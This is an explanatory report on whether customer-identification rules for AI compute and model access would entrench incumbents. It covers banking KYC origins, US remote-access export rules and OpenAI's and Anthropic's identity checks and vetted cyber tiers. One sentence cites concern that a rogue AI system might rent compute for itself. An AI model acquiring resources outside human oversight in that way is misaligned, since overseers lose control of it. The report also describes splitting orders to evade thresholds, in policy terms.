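# Would customer identification rules for AI access entrench incumbents and push users elsewhere?

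## How customer identification works, and why it might change the AI market

Customer identification means checking who a customer is before serving them, and keeping a record of it. Banks call it "know your customer", or KYC, and have done it for decades because governments require it to help detect money laundering (disguising the criminal origin of money), terrorist financing and sanctions evasion. Governments and AI companies are now starting to require similar checks on customers who want to use the strongest AI models or rent large amounts of compute, the computing power that trains and runs those models. The main concern with AI is that a customer may plan to attack computer networks, develop a biological weapon or get around export controls.

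Proposals for AI borrow heavily from banking, in vocabulary as well as procedure. They may also inherit the side effects of the banks' checks.

### Origins in banking

The American rules go back to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. The FDIC, one of the main US bank supervisors, says in its manual *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025) that the act's purpose is to make financial institutions keep appropriate records and file certain reports on currency transactions and customer relationships. According to Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a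 day, some customers broke large sums into smaller ones, which bankers call structuring.

Congress and the Treasury added to the banks' duties in stages, according to a proposal to reform those duties by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN, 2026), the Treasury bureau that administers the act. A 1992 law let the Treasury set minimum standards for anti-money-laundering programs, including a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit. The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the September 11 attacks in 2001, made such programs mandatory and introduced the customer identification program (CIP), the written procedure by which a firm collects and verifies its customers' identifying information. In 2016 FinCEN added explicit rules on due diligence, the wider inquiry into a customer's owners, purposes and risks.

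Other countries have similar rules, largely because of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 founded in 1989. It publishes 40 Recommendations, which its members write into their own laws. It cannot legislate, but it publishes lists of jurisdictions with weak safeguards and can call on members to treat customers from those places with extra caution.

### A bank's procedure, from first question to police report

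Before opening an account, a US bank must obtain the customer's name, address, identification number and, for an individual, date of birth, according to *Customer identification program requirements for banks* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Americans must give a taxpayer identification number. Foreigners can instead give the number of a passport or another government document that shows nationality or residence and has a photograph or similar safeguard. Someone with no street address may use that of a relative or other contact. The rule covers accounts, so cashing a check or sending a single wire transfer does not make someone a customer, according to *Customer Identification Program* from the FFIEC, the council through which US bank supervisors coordinate their examinations.

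The bank then verifies the customer's identity within a reasonable time after the account opens. It can inspect documents, such as a driver's license for a person or articles of incorporation for a company. It can also compare the customer's answers with a credit agency's files or a public database, or ask another bank for a reference. The legal standard is a "reasonable belief" that the bank knows the customer's true identity. Under FFIEC guidance, the bank need not confirm every detail, only enough to support that belief. For customers it cannot verify, the bank's written procedures should set out when to refuse the account, what the customer may do while checks continue, when to close the account and when to alert the authorities. The bank keeps the identifying information for five years after the account closes.

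A company's name and address reveal little about who profits from it or runs it. Banks must therefore identify its "beneficial owners", whom FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) define as every individual who owns 25% or more of the company, directly or through other companies, plus one individual who has significant responsibility for running it. In FinCEN's example, companies A and B each own half of the customer. Allan owns 60% of A and Betty owns the other 40%, while Betty, Carl and Diane each own a third of B. Allan therefore indirectly owns 30% of the customer (60% of 50%), and Betty owns 36⅔% (20% through A and 16⅔% through B). The bank must identify Allan and Betty as owners, but not Carl or Diane, who own 16⅔% each. The bank does not have to trace any of this itself. It may accept what the company's representative states, unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on the answer.

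The US rules for this step are changing. Since February 2026, banks have not had to repeat the check each time an existing corporate customer opens another account. In August, FinCEN ended a separate requirement that US companies report their owners to the government, but banks must still ask for this information, as Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* notes. On November 17, FinCEN proposed making the February change permanent, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). The proposal would also stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number for a company's owner. The tax authority issues these taxpayer numbers to people who cannot get a Social Security number.

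Once the bank knows who the customer is, it needs to understand what the account is for, which it uses to build a risk profile. The FFIEC's *Customer Due Diligence* lists the main factors as the products the customer uses, the type of customer and where they live or trade. There are no compulsory categories, and no single indicator determines the customer's risk. The purpose of an ordinary customer's ordinary account is usually obvious, so the bank may have nothing more to ask. Riskier customers face what banks call enhanced due diligence, and may have to explain the source of their wealth, produce financial statements, name their major customers and suppliers, or estimate how much money will cross borders.

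The bank then monitors the account against this profile. If a small import business starts moving ten times its usual sums, the bank should notice and find out why. A change of ownership, a subpoena or bad press can also prompt a review. FFIEC guidance sets no timetable for updating customer files, so a quiet account's file may go years without an update.

The last step is reporting to the authorities. Under the eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a bank must file a suspicious activity report when a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank suspects that the money is criminal or that the customer is trying to evade the rules. It must also file when the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for that customer, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation. The bank must file within 30 days of first detecting the facts, or 60 if it has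 not identified a suspect. It must not tell the customer about the report, so someone who loses an account afterwards may never learn why. Because the law also protects the bank from liability to the person it reports, a bank in doubt has good reason to file.

### The risk-based approach

Some of these requirements apply to nearly every new customer. A bank collects the four items even if the account looks harmless, and the 25% ownership threshold is the same whatever the customer's risk. Most of the remaining work depends on risk, so banks ask riskier customers more questions and monitor them more closely. This is the "risk-based approach", the subject of Recommendation 1 in FATF (2012).

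This principle has been hard to apply. FATF (2025) noted that about 1.4 billion people still had no bank account, and revised its standards to give banks more confidence in using simplified checks. Countries must now allow and encourage such checks where the risk is lower. Measures must be "proportionate", which FATF defines as matching the level of risk and effectively reducing it. Supervisors must also take account of the precautions a bank already has in place, so that they don't push it into overcompliance. US regulators wrote in 2021, in a passage that JD Supra reproduces, that no type of customer is automatically higher risk and that banks are "neither prohibited nor discouraged" from serving any class of customer. They are now considering a broader reform that would have banks concentrate on higher-risk customers and supervisors on serious failures. It was still a proposal in late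 October 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

Regulators keep repeating the principle because it leaves the judgment to the bank, whose incentives lean toward refusal. A bank may face a penalty for accepting a customer who turns out to be a criminal, but it loses only some fees by turning away an honest one. Where those fees are small, refusing a customer can be cheaper than investigating them. An AI company under a similar rule would face the same calculation, though with different fees and dangers.

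### Where a check could sit in AI

Several transactions connect the factory that makes an AI chip to the person who uses a chatbot, and in each one, one party can ask who the other is.

The earliest point at which a customer can be identified is the sale of the chip. A manufacturer or dealer can identify the buyer and refuse the sale, but has little control over the chip afterwards. Egan and Heim call export controls on chips "blunt by necessity" for this reason. Once a chip has left the country, nobody can recall it or control how it is used, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into one large cluster.

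Rented compute gives the supplier more lasting control. Most AI developers rent chips from a compute provider, usually a cloud company, instead of building their own data centers, and the provider can cut off access at any time. The provider also knows how much each customer uses, because it bills by the hour, and it can convert chip-hours into a total number of calculations. In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed a threshold on that total, and suggested setting it at the amount of computation used to train the leading models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. This would have exempted all but a handful of customers. Those above the threshold would go through checks similar to a bank's, providing incorporation papers, naming their directors and beneficial owners, and stating their purpose. The provider would then monitor for use that did not fit that purpose. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department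 proposed that cloud companies check their customers' identities. Nover's *Banking rules are coming to AI* traces that plan back to the Bank Secrecy Act.

However, compute providers see less than banks do. A bank sees each payment, whereas a cloud company may know only that a customer ran a thousand chips for a month. Some providers sell "confidential" computing, which makes it impossible for them to see the customer's data. A developer could also copy structuring by splitting one large project among several providers, each of which would see what looks like a modest customer. And if the customer is a reseller of compute or model access, the provider may not know who the final user is.

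Further along the chain, AI companies sell access to finished models. Software developers usually connect through a programming interface, which lets their programs send requests to the model and receive answers. The AI company can identify the developer and monitor the traffic, but it does not necessarily know who uses the developer's product, much as a bank that makes payments for another bank does not deal with that bank's depositors. Members of the public more often use a consumer chat account. The company deals with these users directly, but there are a very large number of them, and most want help with everyday tasks such as emails or homework. Full due diligence on each one would be far out of proportion to the risk.

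BlueDot, an organization that runs courses on AI safety, describes checks that a company could make on users of risky capabilities. The company could ask for an identity document or a photograph, ask about the intended use, build a risk profile, monitor the model's inputs and outputs, and report suspicious activity to the police. A genuine security firm might then get help finding weak points in a bank's systems, while an unknown customer in North Korea would not. BlueDot also notes that people confide in chatbots, sometimes as they would in a therapist, and that an identity check ties those conversations to a legal name, a drawback with no close parallel in banking.

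All of this assumes that users have to keep coming back to a supplier. Users of a closed model do, because it runs only on the servers of its developer or a licensed host, which can refuse any request. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, as files that anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. After the download, users need no account and send the developer no requests, so the developer can't monitor their use or cut them off. The download page could ask for identification, but the first person to pass the check could post a copy elsewhere, and later users could download it without identifying themselves.

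Hardware is a partial obstacle to running open-weight models. The most capable ones need more computing power than most people own, and a user who rents it becomes a compute provider's customer. But an identification threshold designed to cover the training of the largest models would normally not apply to someone who rents a few chips to run one.

### Five questions about side effects

Customer identification could change the AI market in two ways. First, it could entrench incumbents, the firms already established in the market. A compliance program needs written procedures, trained staff and an audit before it checks any customers, and large firms can spread these costs over more sales. Second, the lopsided incentives of the risk-based approach could lead providers to engage in what bankers call de-risking, which means dropping whole groups of customers, such as everyone in a particular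 country, instead of judging each case.

Requiring an identity document might also shut out many people who want to use the best AI systems for lawful purposes but have no passport or fixed address, or cannot safely give their real name. Others could pass the check but would rather not take it, and they could switch to open-weight models or less demanding providers. It is unclear how many would leave, and whether they would include the people the rules aim to stop.

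The fifth question is who sets the threshold, chooses the acceptable documents and decides which firms are exempt. Egan and Heim recommend that government design its scheme with industry, which has the technical knowledge. The largest firms have the most staff to send to this work, and they might shape the rules to benefit themselves at the public's expense.

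## Rules on who may rent computing power

Since 2023, researchers and the US government have drawn up several schemes to identify who rents AI chips. Of those described below, only an export control that the Commerce Department issued in November is in force as of December 2026. It applies when a data center supplies large amounts of compute to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

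| Measure | Who must check | Which customers | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme, 2023 | US compute providers | All | Total calculations near those used to train GPT-4 | Research proposal |
| Commerce Department proposal, January 2024 | US cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Foreign | None for identity checks; large training runs for reports | Apparently never made final |
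| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Chip exporters | Buyers in most of the world | Varied by country | Never enforced; rescinded November 2026 |
| Interim final rule, November 2026 | Chip sellers and data center operators | Companies with a headquarters or parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country | Roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips | In force |
| Remote Access Security Act | Left to the Commerce Department | Foreign | Left to the Commerce Department | Passed the House in January 2026 |

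### Checks on the largest training runs

In 2023, US cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced chips. Export controls from October 2022 prevented Chinese companies from buying the best American chips, but not from using the same chips through the cloud. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have banned that access. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because they expected it to reduce American cloud companies' market share while China built up its own technology or found access elsewhere. They preferred to identify the largest customers, so that the government could see who was training powerful models and restrict particular firms.

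The suggested threshold is the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform almost 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, and a well-run project might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, training GPT-4 would take about 14 million chip-hours, or $28 million at $2 per chip-hour. A university laboratory or an ordinary startup would stay well below the threshold.

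Above the threshold, providers would identify the company and its owners, keep records, look for fraud and report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile. The government would write these profiles, whereas a bank has to judge for itself what looks suspicious. The Commerce Department could also forbid providers from selling above-threshold compute to companies on its Entity List of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American technology. Egan and Heim also wanted providers to confirm that every large customer was a legitimate legal entity, partly so that a rogue AI system could not rent compute for itself.

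The claim that the rules would affect few firms depends on regular adjustments to the threshold. As chips become cheaper, more customers can afford enough computing power to exceed a fixed threshold. As training methods improve, developers can build an equally capable model with fewer calculations, so the government might want to lower the threshold, which would cover still more customers. Egan and Heim therefore recommended that officials reassess the threshold periodically with industry.

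Their scheme also had a gap that matters for competition, because a company that trains models in its own data center has no outside provider to check it, while a smaller rival that rents the same chips does. Egan and Heim suggested that large technology companies might have to monitor and record their internal use too, but left this for further research. They did not address the compute needed to run finished models.

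### The 2024 proposal for foreign customers

The Commerce Department was first concerned with foreign hackers who rented American servers for theft or espionage and quickly moved to new ones. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 in January 2021 to make cloud companies identify such customers. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added duties concerning AI. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security combined the two in a proposed regulation, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published that January.

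The proposal covered "infrastructure as a service", which means renting out servers where customers run their own software and store their own data. Every US company selling this service would have needed a customer identification program for its foreign customers. The proposal set no minimum amount of computing power, since a hacker may need only one small server. Providers told the department that they had no uniform set of questions for new customers, although they normally asked for an email address and a means of payment. The proposal would also have required them to collect a name, a physical address, a telephone number and the internet addresses from which the customer connected.

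Americans were exempt from the identity check, but a provider can't tell that a customer is American without asking, so it would probably have had to ask every customer at least one question.

The proposal would have required US providers to ensure that their foreign resellers verified their own customers, so that the checks reached the final users. A provider in Virginia, for example, would have been responsible for a reseller's checks in Vietnam.

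The AI part required a report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer and disclose the training run's existence. A foreign reseller would send its report to the US provider, which would forward it to the department. The Secretary of Commerce was to decide which models the requirement covered. Until then, Executive Order 14110 set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations, about five times the estimate for training GPT-4, and a minimum size for the computing cluster.

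The department could also have prohibited or restricted accounts through two "special measures". One would have applied to people in a foreign country where many people used or sold American cloud services for cyberattacks, and the other to individual foreigners with a record of doing so. Before using either, the department would have had to investigate and find reasonable grounds.

Both executive orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions. Its civil penalty is the greater of twice the value of the transaction or $250,000, an amount the government raises with inflation. A willful violation can bring a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison. These penalties are heavy for a small cloud company. Many commenters also worried about the cost of compliance, although the proposal included a way to get an exemption.

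The Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule. On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, and with it the instructions to require training reports and checks by foreign resellers. He did not revoke his own 2021 order, so the department could still finalize the basic identity check, but it does not appear to have done so.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, the Biden administration also tried to control where AI chips went. The Bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with terms that varied by country. It also restricted exports of the weights of certain advanced closed models.

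Access to chips under the rule depended on the buyer's nationality as well as the chip's destination. In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, the research firm SemiAnalysis gave the example of the Swedish carmaker Volvo, which the rule would have treated as Chinese, limiting its access to chips, because the Chinese company Geely owns most of it.

Industry and allied governments protested the rule. In May 2025 the Bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally rescind it until it issued the November 2026 rule. During those 18 months, companies could not be sure which parts still reflected the Bureau's view of the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

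### The rule now in force

On November 19, 2026, the Bureau put into effect a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), to stop companies that cannot buy advanced chips from renting them in a third country. The rule uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because a recent executive order changed the government's term. Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the Bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

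The Bureau had to reconcile the rule with its earlier position. In 2009, it advised that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export regulations, and it repeated this in 2014. Under that position, nothing is exported because the customer uses the chip but never receives it. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the new rule narrows that position considerably but does not entirely reverse it.

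The rule regulates the chips instead of the rental. A company needs a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when it has "knowledge" that a data center anywhere in the world will use them to supply a significant volume of compute to certain customers. The Bureau reviews each application individually, so the rule does not ban these services outright. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user.

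A separate part of the rule requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

### What 12 million units amount to

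A "significant volume" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. US export regulations calculate a chip's TPP by multiplying the trillions of operations it can perform per second by the bit length of the numbers. The H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

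Dividing the threshold by each chip's TPP gives the number of chips:

| Nvidia chip | Release | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| H100 | 2022 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 | 2024 | 36,000 | 333 |

A typical server holds eight H100s, so the threshold equals about 95 servers. That is far more than a small software company would rent, but little for a company that trains leading models. According to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, the Chinese company INF Tech rented 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips through a data center in Indonesia. If these were B200s, they totaled about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold.

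The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had an exception for small quantities that let exporters send any one recipient up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*. That was about 1,700 H100s a year, more than twice the new threshold, although the exception covered a different set of buyers and counted purchases instead of rented capacity.

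The new threshold also differs from Egan and Heim's because it measures the capacity available at one time, regardless of how long the customer uses it. At the 40% rate assumed above, 760 H100s would need just over two years to do the computation used to train GPT-4. The rule therefore covers customers far below the scale that Egan and Heim had in mind, but only if they are headquartered in places the rule targets. It also covers customers who only run finished models.

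A fixed capacity threshold becomes stricter as chips improve. In 2020, a data center could have rented out 2,400 of the best Nvidia chips before crossing it. With B200s, the limit is 333, and it will fall further as chips get faster unless the Bureau raises the threshold.

### Headquarters, parents and linked data centers

These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered, in Macau or a country in the Bureau's Group D:5. Group D:5 lists countries under a US arms embargo. It includes more than 20 countries, among them China, Iran, North Korea and Sudan, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. For this purpose, China includes Hong Kong.

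A customer counts as Chinese if it or its parent company is based in China, wherever its staff work. The Singapore office of a Chinese company therefore counts. By the reasoning SemiAnalysis applied to the 2025 rule, Volvo Cars in Gothenburg would too, because its parent is Chinese. A Singaporean company with no parent in an embargoed country does not count, even if all its engineers are Chinese citizens.

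This test resembles the banks' search for beneficial owners, but a chip seller needs to find the ultimate parent company and where it is headquartered, rather than the individuals who own it. The Bureau also expects due diligence on "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the listed countries, so a Chinese minority shareholder may prompt further questions even when the ultimate parent is headquartered elsewhere.

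Chips split between buildings can still count together toward the threshold, because the rule adds up compute across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents 400 H100s at each of two sites to the same Chinese company. Each site supplies about 6.3 million TPP. If the sites are linked, the total is 12.7 million and the license requirement applies. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves such customers from the rest.

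It is less clear whether several customers' computing power should be added together. The Bureau's introduction refers to compute provided "to or for an entity" with the relevant headquarters, while Morrison Foerster refer to "companies" in the plural. A data center with ten unrelated Chinese customers, each renting 100 H100s, would be well below the threshold if each customer were counted separately, but above it if they were counted together. Morrison Foerster advise companies to comment on the counting method, among other points.

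Here too, a customer could stay below the threshold by splitting an order, for example by renting 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. Egan and Heim thought that providers would have to work with each other and with the government to detect such evasion.

### Why a seller must know its customer's customers

Suppose a server manufacturer sells 2,000 H100s to a data center in Norway. The data center rents 1,000 of them to a local reseller, which rents 800 to a company in Singapore with a parent in Shenzhen. If the manufacturer knows of this arrangement, it needs a license even though its own customer is Norwegian. The rule covers "direct or indirect access", and the 800 chips amount to about 12.7 million TPP.

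The manufacturer cannot protect itself by choosing not to find out who uses its chips. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company willfully avoids the facts. A careful manufacturer would therefore ask the data center, before the sale, who rents the chips, how many each customer uses and who owns those customers. The data center has to ask the reseller the same questions.

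These duties continue after the sale. If the Norwegian data center has no Chinese customers when it buys the chips but takes one on a year later, the change of use can itself require a license, which the data center must apply for even if it was not a party to the original export. The duties can also apply when the chips are built into a foreign product. Export rules normally disregard a small share of American parts in foreign-made goods, but not when someone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use.

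A small data center company may face questions from its chip supplier that no regulator in its own country would ask. It may also have to reveal its customer list to a supplier, or to a larger cloud company that it buys capacity from and competes with. The 2024 proposal would have extended identity checks from American cloud providers to their foreign resellers. The 2026 rule starts with the chip and can reach foreign data centers that have no contract with an American cloud company.

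### Existing contracts and the comment period

The Bureau issued the measure as an "interim final rule", which can take effect before the public has commented. The Bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and may revise the rule afterwards. Companies have to comply in the meantime.

Data centers already supplying a significant volume of computing power to covered customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", so they could lose access to the next generation of chips. Shipments already in transit when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day allowance, subject to conditions.

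Some of these data centers may argue that they did nothing wrong, because the Bureau had advised for years that remote access was not an export. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about whether such earlier arrangements were legal "significant but contestable".

The deadline has already affected business. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. Some of those deals may resume under a license and others have ended for good, so it is too early to treat the total as the rule's lasting cost.

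### Congress and other countries

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. The bill would extend export controls to cloud services. Introl describes the bill as closing the gap that let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy. It would need the Senate's approval and the president's signature to become law.

The November rule already covers part of what the bill would. Under it, the Bureau regulates remote access through the movement and use of chips, and has to reconcile this with its opinions from 2009 and 2014. A statute could give the Bureau clear authority over the rental itself. It would also be harder than a rule for a later administration to undo. The AI Diffusion Rule lasted four months before officials stopped defending it.

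Other governments have mostly regulated different parts of the AI supply chain. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. The resulting duties fall on the model's developer, and the threshold does not require companies that rent out chips to identify their customers. China requires real-name registration for many internet services as a general control on who is online, but it has no special threshold for AI compute. American export law may still give a European data center a strong reason to find out who owns a customer, even if the AI Act does not require it to ask.

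## Identity checks for using AI models

The rules on compute concern companies that rent hundreds of chips. Someone who only wants to use a finished model gets it from its developer or a licensed host, and companies introduced identity checks for these users before the government acted. OpenAI began asking some business customers for an identity document in April 2025, and Anthropic began checking some users of its Claude models about a year later. Apart from age checks required by law in some places, these checks are company policy, and the companies can tighten, loosen or drop them.

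### OpenAI's checks

OpenAI first applied identity checks to organizations that connect their own software to its models through its API. Singh (2025) reported in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* that an organization might have to show a government identity document from a supported country to use some upcoming models. Each document could be used to verify only one organization every 90 days. An OpenAI support reply in the forum thread *My API key test Null because I can’t validate org* lists reuse within that period as one reason for refusal. Someone opening accounts in bulk could therefore verify only about four a year with one passport.

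OpenAI has since tightened the limit. Under its *API Organization Verification*, an individual can verify only one account or organization. A product may now require a business check, an identity check or both. For the business check, the organization gives its legal name, address and intended use of OpenAI, and may have to supply a tax or registration number and official documents. OpenAI may compare these with public records and run "compliance or risk screening". For the identity check, a person photographs a physical passport, driver's license or similar document and may also have to take a selfie. OpenAI does not accept scans or digital licenses.

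An organization that fails OpenAI's identity check keeps the access it already had. OpenAI's staff cannot override the result, and the organization may never learn what went wrong because they cannot give details about it.

This procedure identifies the organization and one person who acts for it, but not everyone who uses the account. Litan, an analyst, told IT Brew (2025) that OpenAI's check was simpler but "less enterprise-centric" than Microsoft's system, which connects to a company's staff records.

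On January 20, 2026, OpenAI switched on software that estimates the ages of ordinary ChatGPT users, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* ("What! ChatGPT wants face scans and real names too?"). The software uses signals such as the topics a user discusses, when they are active and how old the account is, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. If it estimates that the user may be under 18, OpenAI moves the account to a teen version with extra safeguards. An adult can reverse this by sending a selfie, an identity document or both to Persona, a San Francisco company that checks identities for other firms. Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only the user's date of birth or estimated age. An adult who declines the check can stay in the teen version.

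OpenAI's age check is compulsory in Italy, and users who miss the deadline can have their accounts restricted or deactivated, according to the company's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*.

Some ChatGPT users must also prove who they are. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* describes "occasional" requests for a government document to confirm that a user is eligible, and allows no exceptions. On June 17, 2026, a developer posted a screenshot of a request that also asked for a live video of the user turning their head and blinking. 新智元 concluded that the checks were spreading from flagged accounts to the general public. That may be right, but a screenshot doesn't show how many people received the request.

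### Anthropic's checks

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identity documents in April 2026, according to TechRadar. It also uses Persona for these checks. Users show a physical passport, driver's license or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Persona holds the images, but Anthropic can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it does not use them to train its models.

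Anthropic's privacy policy changes, which took effect on July 8, apply to the Free, Pro and Max plans that individuals use, but not to business plans or the programming interface, according to the company's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. The policy covers facial geometry templates, which are measurements of a face that software can match against the photograph on a document. Illinois law sets penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation for collecting such data without proper consent, and Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle a case under that law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (2026).

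A spokesperson said the requirement applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts Anthropic had flagged for possible violations but had not banned. The document check gives these users a way to appeal and keep their accounts. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports the same.

According to Anthropic's help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, the company might also ask users to verify their identity when they use "certain capabilities", during routine checks of the platform, or for other safety and compliance reasons. The spokesperson may have been describing how Anthropic used the checks in June, while the page describes everything it might use them for. The June version of the page covered only individuals, but under the current version Anthropic also asks organizations for their legal name, address and registration number.

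Anthropic handles age checks separately, because Claude's consumer service is only for adults. If Anthropic disables an account that seems to belong to a minor, the user can verify their age through another company, Yoti, which estimates age from a selfie or reads an identity document. Anthropic receives only a pass or fail result, according to its *Age assurance on Claude*.

### One model in two versions

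Both companies now give vetted customers more access than the public for the most dangerous uses. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is open to the public and has safeguards that block or limit its help with risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has fewer restrictions in those fields and is available only to organizations that pass a review.

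Anthropic launched the first such pair in June 2026. Fable 5 redirected some risky requests to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Such safeguards can also block harmless requests, and Anthropic said at the launch that it was working to reduce these false positives. Customers outside the restricted fields may lose little by staying with the public version. On one test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A specialist who analyzes malicious software loses much more, because the safeguards may interrupt that work.

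This arrangement resembles the banks' risk-based approach. A user may not have to answer any questions to get help with a spreadsheet, but has to answer many to get help testing a network for weaknesses.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels of access for security work: Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Applicants identify themselves, describe their work and confirm that they have the security controls for the level they want. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access and need a paid plan. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. It reviews applicants for Specialized Access in depth with the US government, except that members of an earlier program, Project Glasswing, move to that level without a new review for current models.

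Anthropic requires more than a confirmed identity before it grants access. It considers whether the organization's main business is defensive, whether someone could divert the model to other uses, and whether the applicant's government could compel the organization to hand over access. It is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. After approval, Anthropic by default stores the data it needs to monitor for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

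Anthropic requires the same review of customers who buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They sign in to Anthropic's portal and link their cloud account, so Anthropic learns who they are even though another company sells them the service. This partly closes the gap resellers create, but an approved company could still use its access on behalf of its own customers, so Anthropic requires separate approval for that. A security firm can apply to have its staff run the model on a client's systems and hand over a report, provided the client never sends the model a request or sees its raw output.

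Companies cannot yet apply to sell a scanner or other product built on this access, though Anthropic's own scanner, Claude Security, already runs on Mythos 5.2. The only other route for outside companies is through a partnership that Anthropic announced in August, when it said it was building Mythos 5 into the products of selected partners. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) gives a safety reason for treating direct access differently from access through a product: a user who can prompt the model directly may steer it toward an attack, while one who receives only a finished patch has far less opportunity to do so. Even so, a small security company that is not a partner has to wait while Anthropic and its partners sell products built on Mythos. Axios describes this kind of selective access as a new center of power in cybersecurity,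 because AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools.

OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, formerly Trusted Access for Cyber, which has two levels, Blue and Red. Approved members of Daybreak Blue get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the more capable Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Daybreak Red. Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device that confirms each sign-in and protects the account if someone steals the password. Daybreak is not available in every region, and OpenAI refuses applicants under 18. Members who do not meet the account-security rules return to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect vetting to prevent all misuse and that it also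 relies on other safeguards.

The consequences of declining or failing a check vary a great deal:

| Check | Who faces it | What they provide | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI organization verification | Organizations that want certain models or products | Business details, a physical document and sometimes a selfie | They keep their existing access |
| ChatGPT age check | Users whom the software estimates to be under 18 | A selfie, a document or both | They use the teen version |
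| ChatGPT age check in Italy | Users whom the law requires to verify their age | A selfie, a document or both | They may lose access |
| Claude identity check | Some flagged accounts; possibly users of certain capabilities | A physical document and sometimes a selfie | They may lose the account or the capability |
| Claude age check | Users who seem to be under 18 | A selfie, a document or Yoti's app | The account stays disabled |
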